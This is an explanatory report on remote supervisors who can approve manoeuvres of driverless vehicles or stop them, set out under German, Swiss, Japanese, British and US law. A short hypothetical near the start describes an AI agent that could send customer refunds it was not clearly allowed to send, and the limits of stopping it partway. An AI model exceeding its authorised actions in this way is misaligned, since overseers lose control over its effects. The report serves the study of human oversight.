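# Remote technical supervisors as an oversight model for autonomous AI agents

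## Why the law puts a person outside the machine

A remote supervisor is a person who oversees a machine from somewhere else and can approve its actions or stop it. The role is most developed in road traffic. Several countries let cars, shuttles and lorries use public roads with nobody in charge on board, provided a remote supervisor can approve unusual manoeuvres and shut the vehicle down. A similar problem now arises with AI agents, software systems that carry out whole tasks for someone who is doing something else. Because the problem arose earlier in road traffic, there are already statutes, working control rooms and some failures to learn from.

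### What the vehicle does by itself

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which contains the European Union's current rules, divides driving into operational and tactical functions. Operational functions are the constant small changes in steering, braking and acceleration that keep a vehicle in its lane and out of a crash. Tactical functions are the higher-level decisions about whether and when to overtake, how fast to go, and what to signal to others.

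The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 in its standard J3016, which most of the field uses. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, and a driver watches the road throughout. Under a text in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, only systems at Level 3 and above may let the driver turn away from the driving. A Level 3 system still needs someone in the seat who can take over on request. A Level 4 system drives within certain limits without needing such a person, and if it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a safe stop unaided. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. The driverless vehicles discussed here are Level 4, so they can drive themselves only within their limits.

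People often confuse two limits on a driverless vehicle. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the driving system, such as all the motorways of one country. The operating area is the public roads on which an authority has approved the vehicle. *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"* (Baumann, Bengler and colleagues, 2023), written for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, distinguishes the two because the approved area can include places the driving system can't handle, if a remote person can take the vehicle through them. The area can also be reduced to match what the system can handle. The German government's bill on driverless vehicles, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), suggests excluding places where a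 vehicle could not follow the traffic rules, such as level crossings without barriers.

At Level 3, the driver takes over when the system meets a problem it cannot solve. At Level 4, the vehicle instead enters a minimal-risk state, in which it stands still in the safest place it can reach with its hazard lights on. This deals with most of the danger, but it leaves the passengers sitting in a parked shuttle and traffic stuck behind them. Remote help gives the vehicle a way to get going again. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes remote help as a bridging technology for use while driving systems cannot yet handle every situation that a human driver can.

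### A blocked lane, handled from a distance

Picture a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A delivery van has broken down in the lane ahead. Human drivers deal with this without much thought: each one checks for oncoming traffic, crosses the line and goes round. A driverless car that obeys every traffic rule to the letter stops behind the van and stays there. (The German bill uses nearly the same case to explain why it wants a person in reach.)

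Suppose someone in a control centre only monitors the car remotely, which means observing and assessing the data it sends, such as camera pictures, its position and the state of its systems. The person can see the van and work out what has happened, but monitoring alone does not move the car. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as a precondition for other kinds of help and not as a kind of its own, since it does not directly affect the car's motion.

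Remote assistance begins when the supervisor sends the vehicle information, advice or approval from a distance while it keeps driving itself. Here the car proposes a path round the van. The supervisor checks the pictures to confirm that the van has broken down and is not just the last vehicle in a queue for the lights, then approves the path. The car waits for a gap, chooses its speed, steers across the line and back, and brakes if a cyclist appears from behind the van. Baumann and colleagues also count setting a few waypoints for the car to follow, or correcting its perception, for example by labelling the obstacle as a broken-down vehicle. In every version the driving system checks what it receives before it acts, and it makes the final decision to set off again. The supervisor settles one tactical question, whether to overtake here, and the car remains responsible for the whole operational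 layer.

In remote driving, the person takes over the driving task. A remote driver sits at a desk with a wheel, pedals and screens, judges the gap in oncoming traffic from video, and steers the car round the van in real time. Once past the van, the remote driver can hand the task back to the driving system. Baumann and colleagues call this event-based remote driving, to distinguish it from trips driven remotely from start to finish.

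Continuous remote driving on high-resolution video places much higher demands on delay, bandwidth and stability than remote approval does. An approval is a small message, and the car is stationary while it waits for one, so a short delay matters little. If the link fails halfway round the van, an assisted car's own driving system is still driving it, but a remotely driven car is left in the wrong lane with nobody driving it unless an onboard function stops it. Baumann and colleagues therefore assume that any vehicle under continuous remote driving has an emergency braking function.

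So the test is who performs the driving task. Job titles and much of the literature are poor guides to this. Shi and colleagues found that a 2024 UN discussion document used "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance, while a 2022 research paper used it for all tasks other than driving, including dispatching vehicles and talking to passengers. A company that reports having "remote operators" therefore tells the public very little about how much control those people have over a car.

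Ordering a vehicle to stop does not fit this scheme well. SAE defines remote assistance as help towards continuing a trip, which hardly covers an order to end one. The order is not remote driving either, because the person who gives it never touches the steering or the brakes. Some researchers therefore add a further category, "remote intervention", for acts that override the driving system without taking over its work: releasing a vehicle to start, ordering a safe stop, and switching the system off. Deactivation is the supervisor's order to end autonomous operation, after which the vehicle goes to a minimal-risk state. It needs a separate term because lawmakers cared about it more than about anything else the supervisor can do remotely.

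### The treaty and the missing driver

Germany made technical supervisors compulsory by statute in 2021, mainly because of a treaty from 1968. Operators also have commercial reasons to keep somebody on hand for broken-down vans, but those reasons do not explain why a legislature would require it.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is meant to keep road rules consistent between countries, for safety and cross-border traffic. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. This was uncontroversial until engineers began to build vehicles without one, and lawyers disagreed about how serious a problem that was. Under the strictest reading in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, a legal essay on the road conventions, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle counts as a driver, so at least some automated driving has no driver.

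In September 2018 the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that looks after the road conventions, adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles. UN News' *UN resolution paves way for mass use of driverless cars* (2018) presented it as a step towards their safe use. The resolution is non-binding guidance. According to CLEPA's *UNECE adopted resolution on the deployment of automated vehicles in road traffic*, a notice from the European association of car-parts suppliers, the resolution defines these vehicles in a way that allows them to operate without human intervention, and it calls on governments to write its recommendations into their own law.

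In the reasons attached to the Deutscher Bundestag bill, the German government explained how a person in a control room could satisfy a treaty that requires a driver. In an ordinary car, it argued, the driver guarantees that the vehicle will stop when it has to. A Level 4 vehicle has no driver, but it can keep that guarantee if a human being can deactivate it. The government read the 2018 resolution as accepting this. On that reading, a driverless vehicle is compatible with the Vienna Convention, and with the older Geneva Convention of 1949, if a person inside the vehicle, or only a person outside it at any distance, can switch off the autonomous driving, and if the vehicle and its users meet the resolution's other recommendations. The German act therefore created a "technical supervisor", a human being with the power to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres.

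This is a stretch as treaty interpretation, because drivers do much more than stop the vehicle and the argument treats that one function as the whole role. A strict reader can reply that a person with a stop button and no steering wheel is not a driver, and that a non-binding resolution cannot make them one. Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport does not really dispute the first point. Its slides on the law, *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), explain that the role was introduced to satisfy the Convention and the resolution, especially on deactivation, and that the technical supervisor is no substitute for the driver. *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), from the commercial law firm Luther, says the law had to compensate for the driver's absence, but only "to a limited extent".

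The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2020) then set out an amendment to the treaty. Under the new Article 34bis, the driver requirement counts as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic rules. The UK government (2021) described this technique as "deeming", in which the text still requires a driver but the law treats a compliant machine as satisfying that requirement. The consolidated Convention on the Dutch government's website, Overheid.nl (2022), lists the new definitions as in force from 14 July 2022.

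Germany's act took effect on 28 July 2021, almost a year before the amendment, so its drafters had to include a human to comply with the Convention as it then stood. Article 34bis does not require one. Since July 2022, the Convention's driver requirement no longer prevents a country from allowing driverless vehicles on the road without a remote person, provided its own law permits this. Where a remote person is still compulsory, that is now a domestic choice.

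International rules on the vehicles themselves are not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The duties it lists fall on manufacturers, who must have their safety management audited, monitor vehicles in service and record data. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the draft regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

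There is a better reason to keep the person that does not depend on any treaty. According to the German bill, driving systems are at first expected to be unable to resolve some situations that human drivers settle by cooperating and bending a rule slightly, as they do at the broken-down van. Someone has to judge that crossing the solid line is acceptable this time. This reason supports the power to approve, whereas the treaty argument was about the power to stop. It will weaken as the driving system improves and eventually no longer apply, but the case for being able to stop a misbehaving machine does not weaken in the same way.

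### The same question for software

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with limited human input. Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice. An employee asks an agent to find the cause and put things right, then goes into a meeting. The agent can read and edit the shop's code, run tests, search the order database and send payments. It finds the fault, repairs two files, tests the repair and works out that the shop owes refunds to 412 customers. It is technically able to send the refunds, but its instructions don't clearly allow it to.

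The distinctions used for remote driving apply fairly well to AI agents. An employee who reads the agent's log in real time is monitoring. One who approves refunds for the agent to send is assisting. One who opens the payment system and sends the refunds by hand has taken over the task, much as a remote driver does. Somebody also has to be able to stop the agent, for instance by cutting off its access to the payment system.

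Whether the arrangement works for software is much less clear, because on the road it depends on two properties of the car. First, under the German bill, the driving system handles sudden hazards entirely by itself, and the car is expected to have stopped safely already in most cases where it needs a supervisor's judgement. Second, the car has a safe condition to fall back on. By contrast, if someone halts a software agent after its two-hundredth refund, the job is left half done and the money has already gone out.

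A driverless car and an AI agent both act with nobody beside them. Can a remote supervisor who can approve the machine's actions and stop it really oversee it? The question is harder when one person supervises many machines at once. The bill does not rule out one supervisor for several vehicles, and a company that runs one agent can easily run fifty.

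## The technical supervisor in German law

When Germany opened its roads to driverless vehicles in 2021, it had to define the role of the person supervising them remotely. Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the official online text of the Road Traffic Act, defines the technical supervisor in section 1d(3) and requires a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Sections 1e to 1g set out what the vehicle must be able to do, what the supervisor must do and which data the operator must keep. Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the accompanying operating ordinance, contains the practical detail, from engineering degrees to tyre checks. An act of 12 May 2026 amended both texts but did not change the definition of the role.

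German law defines the technical supervisor by the powers to deactivate the vehicle and to approve manoeuvres. The definition does not include watching the road or steering.

### What the vehicle must do without help

Much of the German law on supervision consists of requirements for the vehicle. Section 1e(2) of the Act lists ten. The first requires the vehicle to handle the driving task within its operating area without a driver and without permanent monitoring by the technical supervisor. The supervisor may check on the vehicle at any time, but the vehicle can't depend on these checks.

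The vehicle must obey the traffic rules by itself. If it can continue only by breaking one, for example by crossing the solid line to pass the broken-down van, it must put itself into a minimal-risk state. It must then propose possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to decide on them. Under section 1e(3), the supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre for the vehicle to carry out when the driving system cannot solve a problem alone.

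The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must enter a minimal-risk state instead of carrying it out. An annex to the ordinance extends this rule to manoeuvres the vehicle itself proposed. An unusual manoeuvre therefore requires the supervisor's approval and must pass the vehicle's check, but either the supervisor or the vehicle's own system can stop the vehicle alone.

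The supervisor and the passengers must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. The vehicle carries out the stop itself, so stopping safely still depends on a driving system that works well enough to find a safe place and reach it. The vehicle must also stop unprompted when it reaches the edge of its operating area or the limits of its abilities, when a fault impairs its driving, and when its radio link is broken or accessed without permission.

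Taken literally, the rule on the link is very strict. Before the authorities approve an operating area, the operator must also prove that the supervisor will be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres there "at all times", and the authorities must withdraw the area's approval if this is no longer the case. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the association of Germany's digital industry, objects that mobile connections routinely drop for short periods, for instance when a vehicle switches networks. It asks for a clarification that suitable backup systems satisfy the requirement. That seems reasonable, as long as someone sets a limit on how long these interruptions may last.

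### Four duties that wait for a signal

Section 1f(2) gives the technical supervisor four duties:

1. Assess an alternative manoeuvre and clear the vehicle to carry it out, as soon as the vehicle signals one. This applies only if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
2. Deactivate the autonomous driving function immediately, as soon as the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
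3. Assess the signals that the vehicle sends about its own condition, and take steps to protect traffic if necessary.
4. Contact the people on board immediately when the vehicle enters a minimal-risk state, and take the necessary steps to protect traffic.

The second duty requires the supervisor to press the stop button when the vehicle signals for it, rather than when the supervisor notices something wrong. The first duty also depends on the vehicle, since it does not arise until the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre.

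The second duty also overlaps with what the vehicle must do anyway. If a fault impairs its driving, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk state. So by the time it has reason to request its own deactivation, it should normally have stopped already. The duty is useful in a fairly narrow case, where the system has detected a problem but has not acted on it.

The third duty leaves more room for judgement. A vehicle might report that a sensor is running hot without requesting action, and an engineer might know from experience what usually happens next. But here too, the supervisor is responding to a signal from the vehicle about its own condition. The fourth duty begins when the vehicle has stopped, and by then the immediate danger is mostly over.

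Under the first duty, the supervisor must clear the manoeuvre once the conditions are met, and may not leave the shuttle standing behind the van for an hour just to be safe. If the data are too poor for a judgement, the duty to approve does not arise, and the vehicle stays where it is.

### An error that the vehicle does not detect

Suppose a camera on a shuttle has slipped slightly in its mount. The driving system now places the kerb a little too far to the right, so the shuttle passes cyclists much too closely all morning. Its self-checks detect no fault, so it sends no request or warning.

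A supervisor could fulfil every duty in section 1f(2) and never learn of the problem. The first two duties don't apply because no signal has arrived, and the third doesn't because the status messages are all fine. The supervisor has the power to deactivate the shuttle at any moment, but the Act states no duty to do so unprompted. It also doesn't oblige the supervisor to watch, and it requires the vehicle to send pictures or other data for judging a situation only when the vehicle requests approval for a manoeuvre.

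If the supervisor happens to be watching the live picture, sees the shuttle brush past a cyclist and does nothing, a court might well find that the general law of negligence imposed a duty to act, even if section 1f(2) does not. That duty would apply only to supervisors who happened to be watching.

Tying the supervisor's duties to signals from the vehicle is defensible because it lets one person look after several vehicles. A supervisor who also had to catch errors the vehicle missed would have to watch it continuously, as a remote driver would, and one person can't do that for many vehicles. The drawback is that the arrangement relies on the vehicle's ability to detect that something is wrong.

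The ordinance is meant to secure that ability before the vehicle goes into service. The manufacturer must analyse how the system reacts to faults. Testers may introduce faults or take the vehicle outside the area it was designed for. The test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than vehicles with human drivers. In service, the vehicle must continuously monitor its own equipment and enter a minimal-risk state if an impairment affects safe driving.

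A few checks do not rely on the vehicle's self-diagnosis. The keeper, roughly the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, must arrange a test drive each day before operation begins, followed by a check of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. A full inspection is due every 90 days. The daily check might find the slipped camera the next morning. Bitkom wants to drop the fixed 90-day interval and let automated self-diagnosis replace the daily test drive, arguing that modern systems test themselves and a drive adds no safety. This is right for the faults that self-tests catch. But the technical supervisor already depends on the vehicle's self-diagnosis, and Bitkom's change would make one of the few other safeguards depend on it too.

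### Who may do the job

Under section 14(1) of the ordinance, a technical supervisor must be an engineer or state-certified technician in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering. A bachelor's degree is enough. The list omits computer science, even though the job consists of supervising software. The supervisor must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and hold a driving licence for its class.

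The supervisor must also be reliable. The authorities require a certificate of criminal record and extracts from two driver registers, and they reject anyone with more than three penalty points. If the keeper appoints a new supervisor or replaces one, it must notify the authority without delay. The keeper may take on the role itself if it meets the same requirements. Otherwise it must appoint a suitable natural person. In either case, it must provide the rooms and computer systems for the work.

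Section 14(2) eases these requirements by letting the technical supervisor, with the keeper's consent, use helpers to fulfil the duties. Helpers need three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade, but no degree. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and each course must end with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Helpers who approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually need the right licence.

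The person who looks at the pictures and clears the shuttle to pass the van does not have to be an engineer. A control room could have one engineer with formal responsibility and a shift of trained helpers who answer most of the requests. The ordinance does not limit how many helpers one supervisor may have. It also does not specify how closely the supervisor must follow their work, apart from a duty to document that they passed their training.

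### No fixed number of vehicles

Neither text contains a supervision ratio. There is none in the ordinance's sections on keepers and supervisors or in the three annexes, which cover technical requirements, data formats and the manufacturer's documents. The closest provision is in the first annex, under which a vehicle in its operating area needs to interact with the technical supervisor only in exceptional situations.

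The ordinance assumes that requests for help will be exceptional, but it does not define "exceptional", limit the number of requests per hour or set a time within which somebody must answer. Requests from one vehicle every ten minutes would be hard to call exceptional. If two hundred vehicles each asked once a day, each request on its own would be exceptional, but the requests could still overwhelm one person if a burst water main stopped thirty of the vehicles at once.

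Authorities can indirectly limit the number of vehicles per supervisor. Deactivation and approval must be possible at all times, and an operator with too few supervisors may fail this requirement. The authority that approves the operating area and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA), which issues the vehicle's operating permit, can also attach conditions, which could include a ratio of vehicles to supervisors. Without such a condition, the operator sets the ratio and has a commercial reason to assign more vehicles to each supervisor.

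### Why tests need somebody on the spot

For vehicles still under test, by contrast, section 1i of the Act requires permanent monitoring during operation, and a physically present technical supervisor must monitor driverless functions. Section 16 of the ordinance repeats this and adds that someone on site must be able to override the system at any time. A test permit normally lasts up to four years and can be extended by two years at a time.

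A test supervisor therefore has to notice errors that the vehicle has missed, while a supervisor in regular operation does not. The difference makes sense because, before the operating permit, nobody has shown that the vehicle recognises its own limits, so a human has to be there in case it doesn't. After the permit, the law treats this ability as settled. Supervision thus changes in one large step from a person who watches all the time to a person somewhere else who waits for a signal.

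No vehicle in Germany held an operating permit for Level 4 on 27 April 2026, according to figures from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) in *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service. The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and around 15 projects were testing driverless buses and shuttles in public transport. None of the Level 4 pilots had moved into regular operation. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz were both aiming to start robotaxi services later that year.

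The remote role in sections 1d to 1f had thus been law for almost five years without anyone performing it in regular service. Any experience German technical supervisors had by then came from tests with a supervisor on site, so it provides little evidence of how well a person in a control room handles signals from several vehicles.

### Who pays after an accident

Under German road law, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injury and damage from its operation whether or not anybody was at fault, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The only exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a technical defect or an error in the driving software. Every vehicle must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. For automated driving, the law has doubled the cap on compensation, to €10 million for injuries to people.

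The driver of an ordinary car is also liable, and the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption does not extend to the technical supervisor, who is liable only under general tort law, for a negligent or deliberate breach of the duties in section 1f(2). A cyclist who sues a technical supervisor therefore has to show what the supervisor did wrong.

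The supervisor's liability also depends on the signals. If the shuttle with the slipped camera hits a cyclist, the supervisor has received no signal and so has probably breached no duty. The keeper's insurer pays, so the cyclist is no worse off than if the shuttle had had a driver. The insurer will then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A supervisor who approved the pass round the van without looking at the pictures would probably have breached a duty, because the vehicle had sent a request and assessing the manoeuvre was the supervisor's job.

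Manufacturers are liable for defective products under a special statute and under general tort law. Lawyers long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A new EU directive establishes that it does and makes it easier for victims to prove a defect in a technically complex system. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The research service reports that, in practice, insurers often fail to recover their money from manufacturers because software errors are hard to prove and the data are hard to get.

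Most of the driver's liability has passed to the keeper and the manufacturer rather than to the technical supervisor. This is fair to supervisors, who cannot prevent problems that nobody shows them, but it also means that liability gives them little reason to look for problems on their own initiative.

### What the log can prove

Section 1g of the Act requires the keeper to store thirteen kinds of data. They include the vehicle's position and speed, the software version, the weather, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. Three entries concern supervision directly: when the autonomous function went on and off, how many alternative manoeuvres the supervisor approved and when, and which commands and information the vehicle received from outside. The keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, an accident or near-accident occurs, the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly,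 or operation is disrupted.

After an accident at the van, an investigator could establish that somebody approved the manoeuvre at 14:32:07 and how long the connection delay was. It would be harder to judge whether the approval was sensible. Camera images are not among the thirteen items, so the log may not contain what the supervisor saw. The list also omits how long the supervisor looked and how many other vehicles were waiting for an answer.

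Bitkom has noticed part of this gap. It argues that investigators lose their most important witness when there is no driver on board, and it proposes requiring a short recording of events around an accident. Such a recording would also help investigators examine the supervisor's decision if it included the images sent to the control room.

An error that the vehicle does not detect can also go unlogged, because the vehicle's own assessment triggers most of the data storage as well as the supervisor's duties. For example, a shuttle that passes cyclists too closely has not swerved, and if its sensors overestimate the distance, it does not register a near-accident either.

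The KBA may collect the data, along with the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications, to check that vehicles operate safely. People with a claim after an accident can demand the data they need from the keeper. The KBA may also pass non-personal data to universities and public bodies for research. This could turn out to be the most useful provision, because researchers could work out from the number and times of approvals how often driverless vehicles request a human decision, which must be known to set a supervision ratio. Operators of test vehicles have to plan for sharing similar figures.

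### What the industry wants changed

Bitkom, which speaks for more than 2,300 companies, published its proposals in February 2026. Three of them concern the people who supervise.

Bitkom wants companies to be able to act as technical supervisor, with employees carrying out the tasks on their behalf. It argues that the present rule assigns an organisation's job to one individual and hinders the operation of large fleets. The treaty argument for requiring a natural person no longer makes that rule necessary. The remaining argument for it is that a named person with checked qualifications is easier to hold to account than a department. But a company could hold the role and still have to name the person on duty at any given time, and Bitkom's proposal would be stronger if it included that requirement.

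The second complaint is about qualifications. Bitkom argues that a general degree is poor evidence that someone can work safely with a particular driving system, and that requiring one excludes capable people without measurably improving safety. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite a 2024 study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering in which companies also considered the requirements too high. They caution that such studies often evaluate the industry's own opinions, so the study and Bitkom's complaint are less independent than they seem.

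The ordinance gives no reason for requiring an engineering degree, but its other provisions suggest one. The supervisor must assess status signals and, when a vehicle has gone to a minimal-risk state, find out why before letting it continue. Both tasks are diagnostic, and an engineering degree plausibly helps with them, but it is hard to see how it helps anyone judge whether a van has broken down. Bitkom's suggestion to split the role by task therefore makes sense, but the rule on helpers already allows much of it, and Bitkom overstates the hurdle. No vehicles were in regular service, so it was not possible to measure whether the requirement made them safer or less safe.

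Third, Bitkom asks for tests to be allowed without staff on site. These would begin with vehicles that already have an operating permit and are waiting for approval of their operating area, and later extend to vehicles under a test permit, with a limited group of passengers. Bitkom notes that passengers behave differently when no staff are on board, and that operators cannot practise for this under the present rules. The first stage would also make the change from constant watching to waiting for signals less abrupt. A sensible version would have someone watch each vehicle remotely and continuously at first, and relax this requirement as evidence came in.

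The amendments of May 2026 granted none of the three. Many of the changes concern other matters. Section 1a of the Act, for example, now calls Level 3 driving "automated", where it used to distinguish "highly" and "fully" automated driving. The change closest to supervision seems to be in section 16(5) of the ordinance. Bitkom had supported a proposal to let the KBA grant all exemptions for test vehicles itself. Under the current text, the KBA can exempt them from section 1e of the Act and from most of the ordinance. The two provisions that require a supervisor on site are section 16 of the ordinance and section 1i of the Act. The KBA cannot exempt test vehicles from section 16, and section 1i is not on the list of possible exemptions.

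### Why the remote driver is a separate role

A technical supervisor may not drive the vehicle from the control room. The ordinance allows manual driving from a seat in the vehicle, and by remote control only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away, which is useful for getting a shuttle out of a garage. If a defect stops the vehicle and someone has to drive it away, that person must go to the vehicle.

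The technical supervisor's duties do not include driving the vehicle remotely. According to the research service, the Remote Driving Ordinance (Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung) permits remote driving. The government issued the ordinance in July 2025, and it took effect that December. Lawmakers could not have just added remote driving to the technical supervisor's duties, because the Act's rules for driverless vehicles apply to a vehicle that performs the driving task without a driver, and a remote driver performs that task.

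A remote driver has to watch the road constantly and can drive only one vehicle at a time, whereas the technical supervisor's duties begin with a signal. Liability should differ too, because the presumption of fault applies to whoever drives, and there is no obvious reason to exempt a driver who sits outside the vehicle. A company could train the same employee for both jobs, but when driving remotely, that employee would stop acting as a technical supervisor and take on the responsibilities of a driver.

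## How other laws assign the same duties

German law assigns the remote role to a human being, whose main duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal, and it does not specify how many vehicles each supervisor may oversee. Lawmakers elsewhere also had to decide whether the duty-holder is a person or a company, whether anyone must watch continuously, who may approve an unusual action or stop the machine, and whether to set a supervision ratio (the number of machines per supervisor on duty) or a time limit for responding. Their decisions often differed from Germany's.

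These questions also come up for drones, cargo ships and driverless work machines. The word "operator" can mislead, because in Switzerland it means a person at a desk, while in Britain it usually means a company.

### Switzerland and the duty to step in

Swiss law is the closest to Germany's. The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), in force since 1 March 2025, requires a natural person to supervise a driverless vehicle whenever it is operating. This person, the operator, must hold a driving licence for the class of vehicle, be sober and fit to drive, and have completed the manufacturer's training, but does not need an engineering degree.

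At the start of a shift, the operator checks that the control-room equipment works. Before switching on the driving system, the operator confirms that the vehicle is inside its approved area and has passed its departure check. On the road, the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre, and the operator confirms it, proposes another or sends the vehicle to a minimal-risk state. If the vehicle has stopped itself, the operator must confirm that the cause is gone before letting the vehicle continue.

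Most of these duties resemble those of a German technical supervisor, but the Swiss duty to deactivate the vehicle is wider. A German supervisor must do so when the vehicle signals that it is necessary, while the Swiss ordinance requires it when necessary and does not mention a signal. Switzerland's Federal Roads Office, ASTRA, explains in its report on the ordinance that the operator may learn of the need from a passenger's message or from their own observation. The operator must also take calls from passengers and from people outside the vehicle, and act on them.

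This rule would help with the shuttle whose camera has slipped in its mount. A passenger who notices that the shuttle keeps passing cyclists too closely can call the operator, who then has a duty to stop it. A cyclist could also report it, but only after the shuttle has driven on. The rule gives the operator a source of warnings that does not depend on the vehicle's self-diagnosis and needs the operator's attention only when somebody calls.

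ASTRA states that operators need not constantly monitor the vehicle, the road and the traffic, and it expects one operator to supervise several vehicles. This is a little awkward, because the operator must stop the vehicle when necessary but does not have to be watching when the need arises. The ordinance limits the consequences for operators by fining them only for deliberate breaches.

The ordinance requires operators to act in good time but sets no limit in seconds. ASTRA explains that the necessary speed varies too much from case to case. That is true of decisions, since a shuttle on a level crossing needs one sooner than a shuttle in a lay-by. The argument is less convincing for the time it takes someone to answer the call, which a regulator could limit without also limiting the time for the decision.

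The ordinance has no supervision ratio either. Instead, an applicant for an operating area must submit a plan for the use of operators and satisfy the canton that there are enough of them, with suitable qualifications, data and workplaces. This seems better than a national ratio, because the right ratio depends on the vehicle and the route. But a keeper that later adds vehicles of the same type has to supply only their chassis numbers, so a fleet could grow from five shuttles to fifty without the keeper having to submit a new staffing plan. The authority can ask for more information, and it can suspend an approval if the conditions no longer hold.

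Evidence on how this works may be slow to arrive, because applicants have no right to have their applications assessed until March 2028 and ASTRA's evaluation is not due until 2030.

### Watching the equipment in Japan

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed "specified automated operation", which is roughly Level 4 driving with no driver. The organisation running the service needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor. The supervisor may ride in the vehicle or work remotely, using equipment that relays pictures and sound from the road.

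A remote supervisor in Japan must continuously watch the monitoring equipment and end the automated operation at once if the equipment stops working properly. Other duties, such as alerting the emergency services and getting somebody to the scene, begin after the vehicle has stopped or had an accident.

The rule on equipment protects a person's ability to see and hear what is happening, which every other kind of help depends on. One person can also make this check for several vehicles, and the Act sets no limit on their number. The check would not catch the slipped camera, though, because the supervisor's duty is to make sure that the pictures arrive, not to check what they show, which might be the shuttle brushing past a cyclist.

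### Licensing the company

Britain has chosen to license an organisation. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows ministers to license "persons" as operators of journeys with no user-in-charge (someone in the vehicle who can take over the driving). In a British statute, "persons" normally includes companies, and the company that runs the fleet is the obvious applicant. The Law Commissions, the public bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, wanted this operator to be responsible for dealing with incidents but did not expect its staff to watch the road all the time.

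The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves the operator's duties to regulations, which may also cover the suspension and withdrawal of licences. The Act's licensing sections are not yet in force. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, has a chapter on operator licensing. According to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*, the government planned a further consultation for the second half of 2026 and regulations from the second half of 2027.

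The part of the Act on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). A robotaxi company can therefore get a permit and start carrying passengers before Britain has decided what to require of its control room.

California and Texas also hold the company responsible. Since July 2026, a 2024 California statute, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The vehicle must have a two-way voice link so that emergency workers can reach a person. Emergency officials can also send the manufacturer a message defining an area, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it.

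The statute sets a fixed response time, which is rare in this field, but the time runs from an official's message. The statute does not limit how long a robotaxi stuck behind a broken-down van may wait for an answer from its own control room. It also lets people outside the company keep vehicles out of a street, whereas Swiss and Japanese supervisors can do this only for the vehicles in their charge.

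Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, even if the owner is far from the vehicle. A 2025 statute added a state authorisation for commercial driverless services. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June on new regulations that require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. Neither statute creates a legal role for the person in the control room. Texas would learn how well a company staffs that room mainly from how its vehicles behave on the street.

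### The standards Senator Markey proposed

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, about remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of those staff had no US driving licence. About half of its remote agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

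On 31 March Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate. He also announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay the connection may have, and what companies must report. At that point the standards were only planned and had no figures, and they did not include a supervision ratio.

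Reporting would be the most useful of the four, because any supervision ratio depends on how often vehicles send help requests, and the companies have shown they won't disclose that figure voluntarily.

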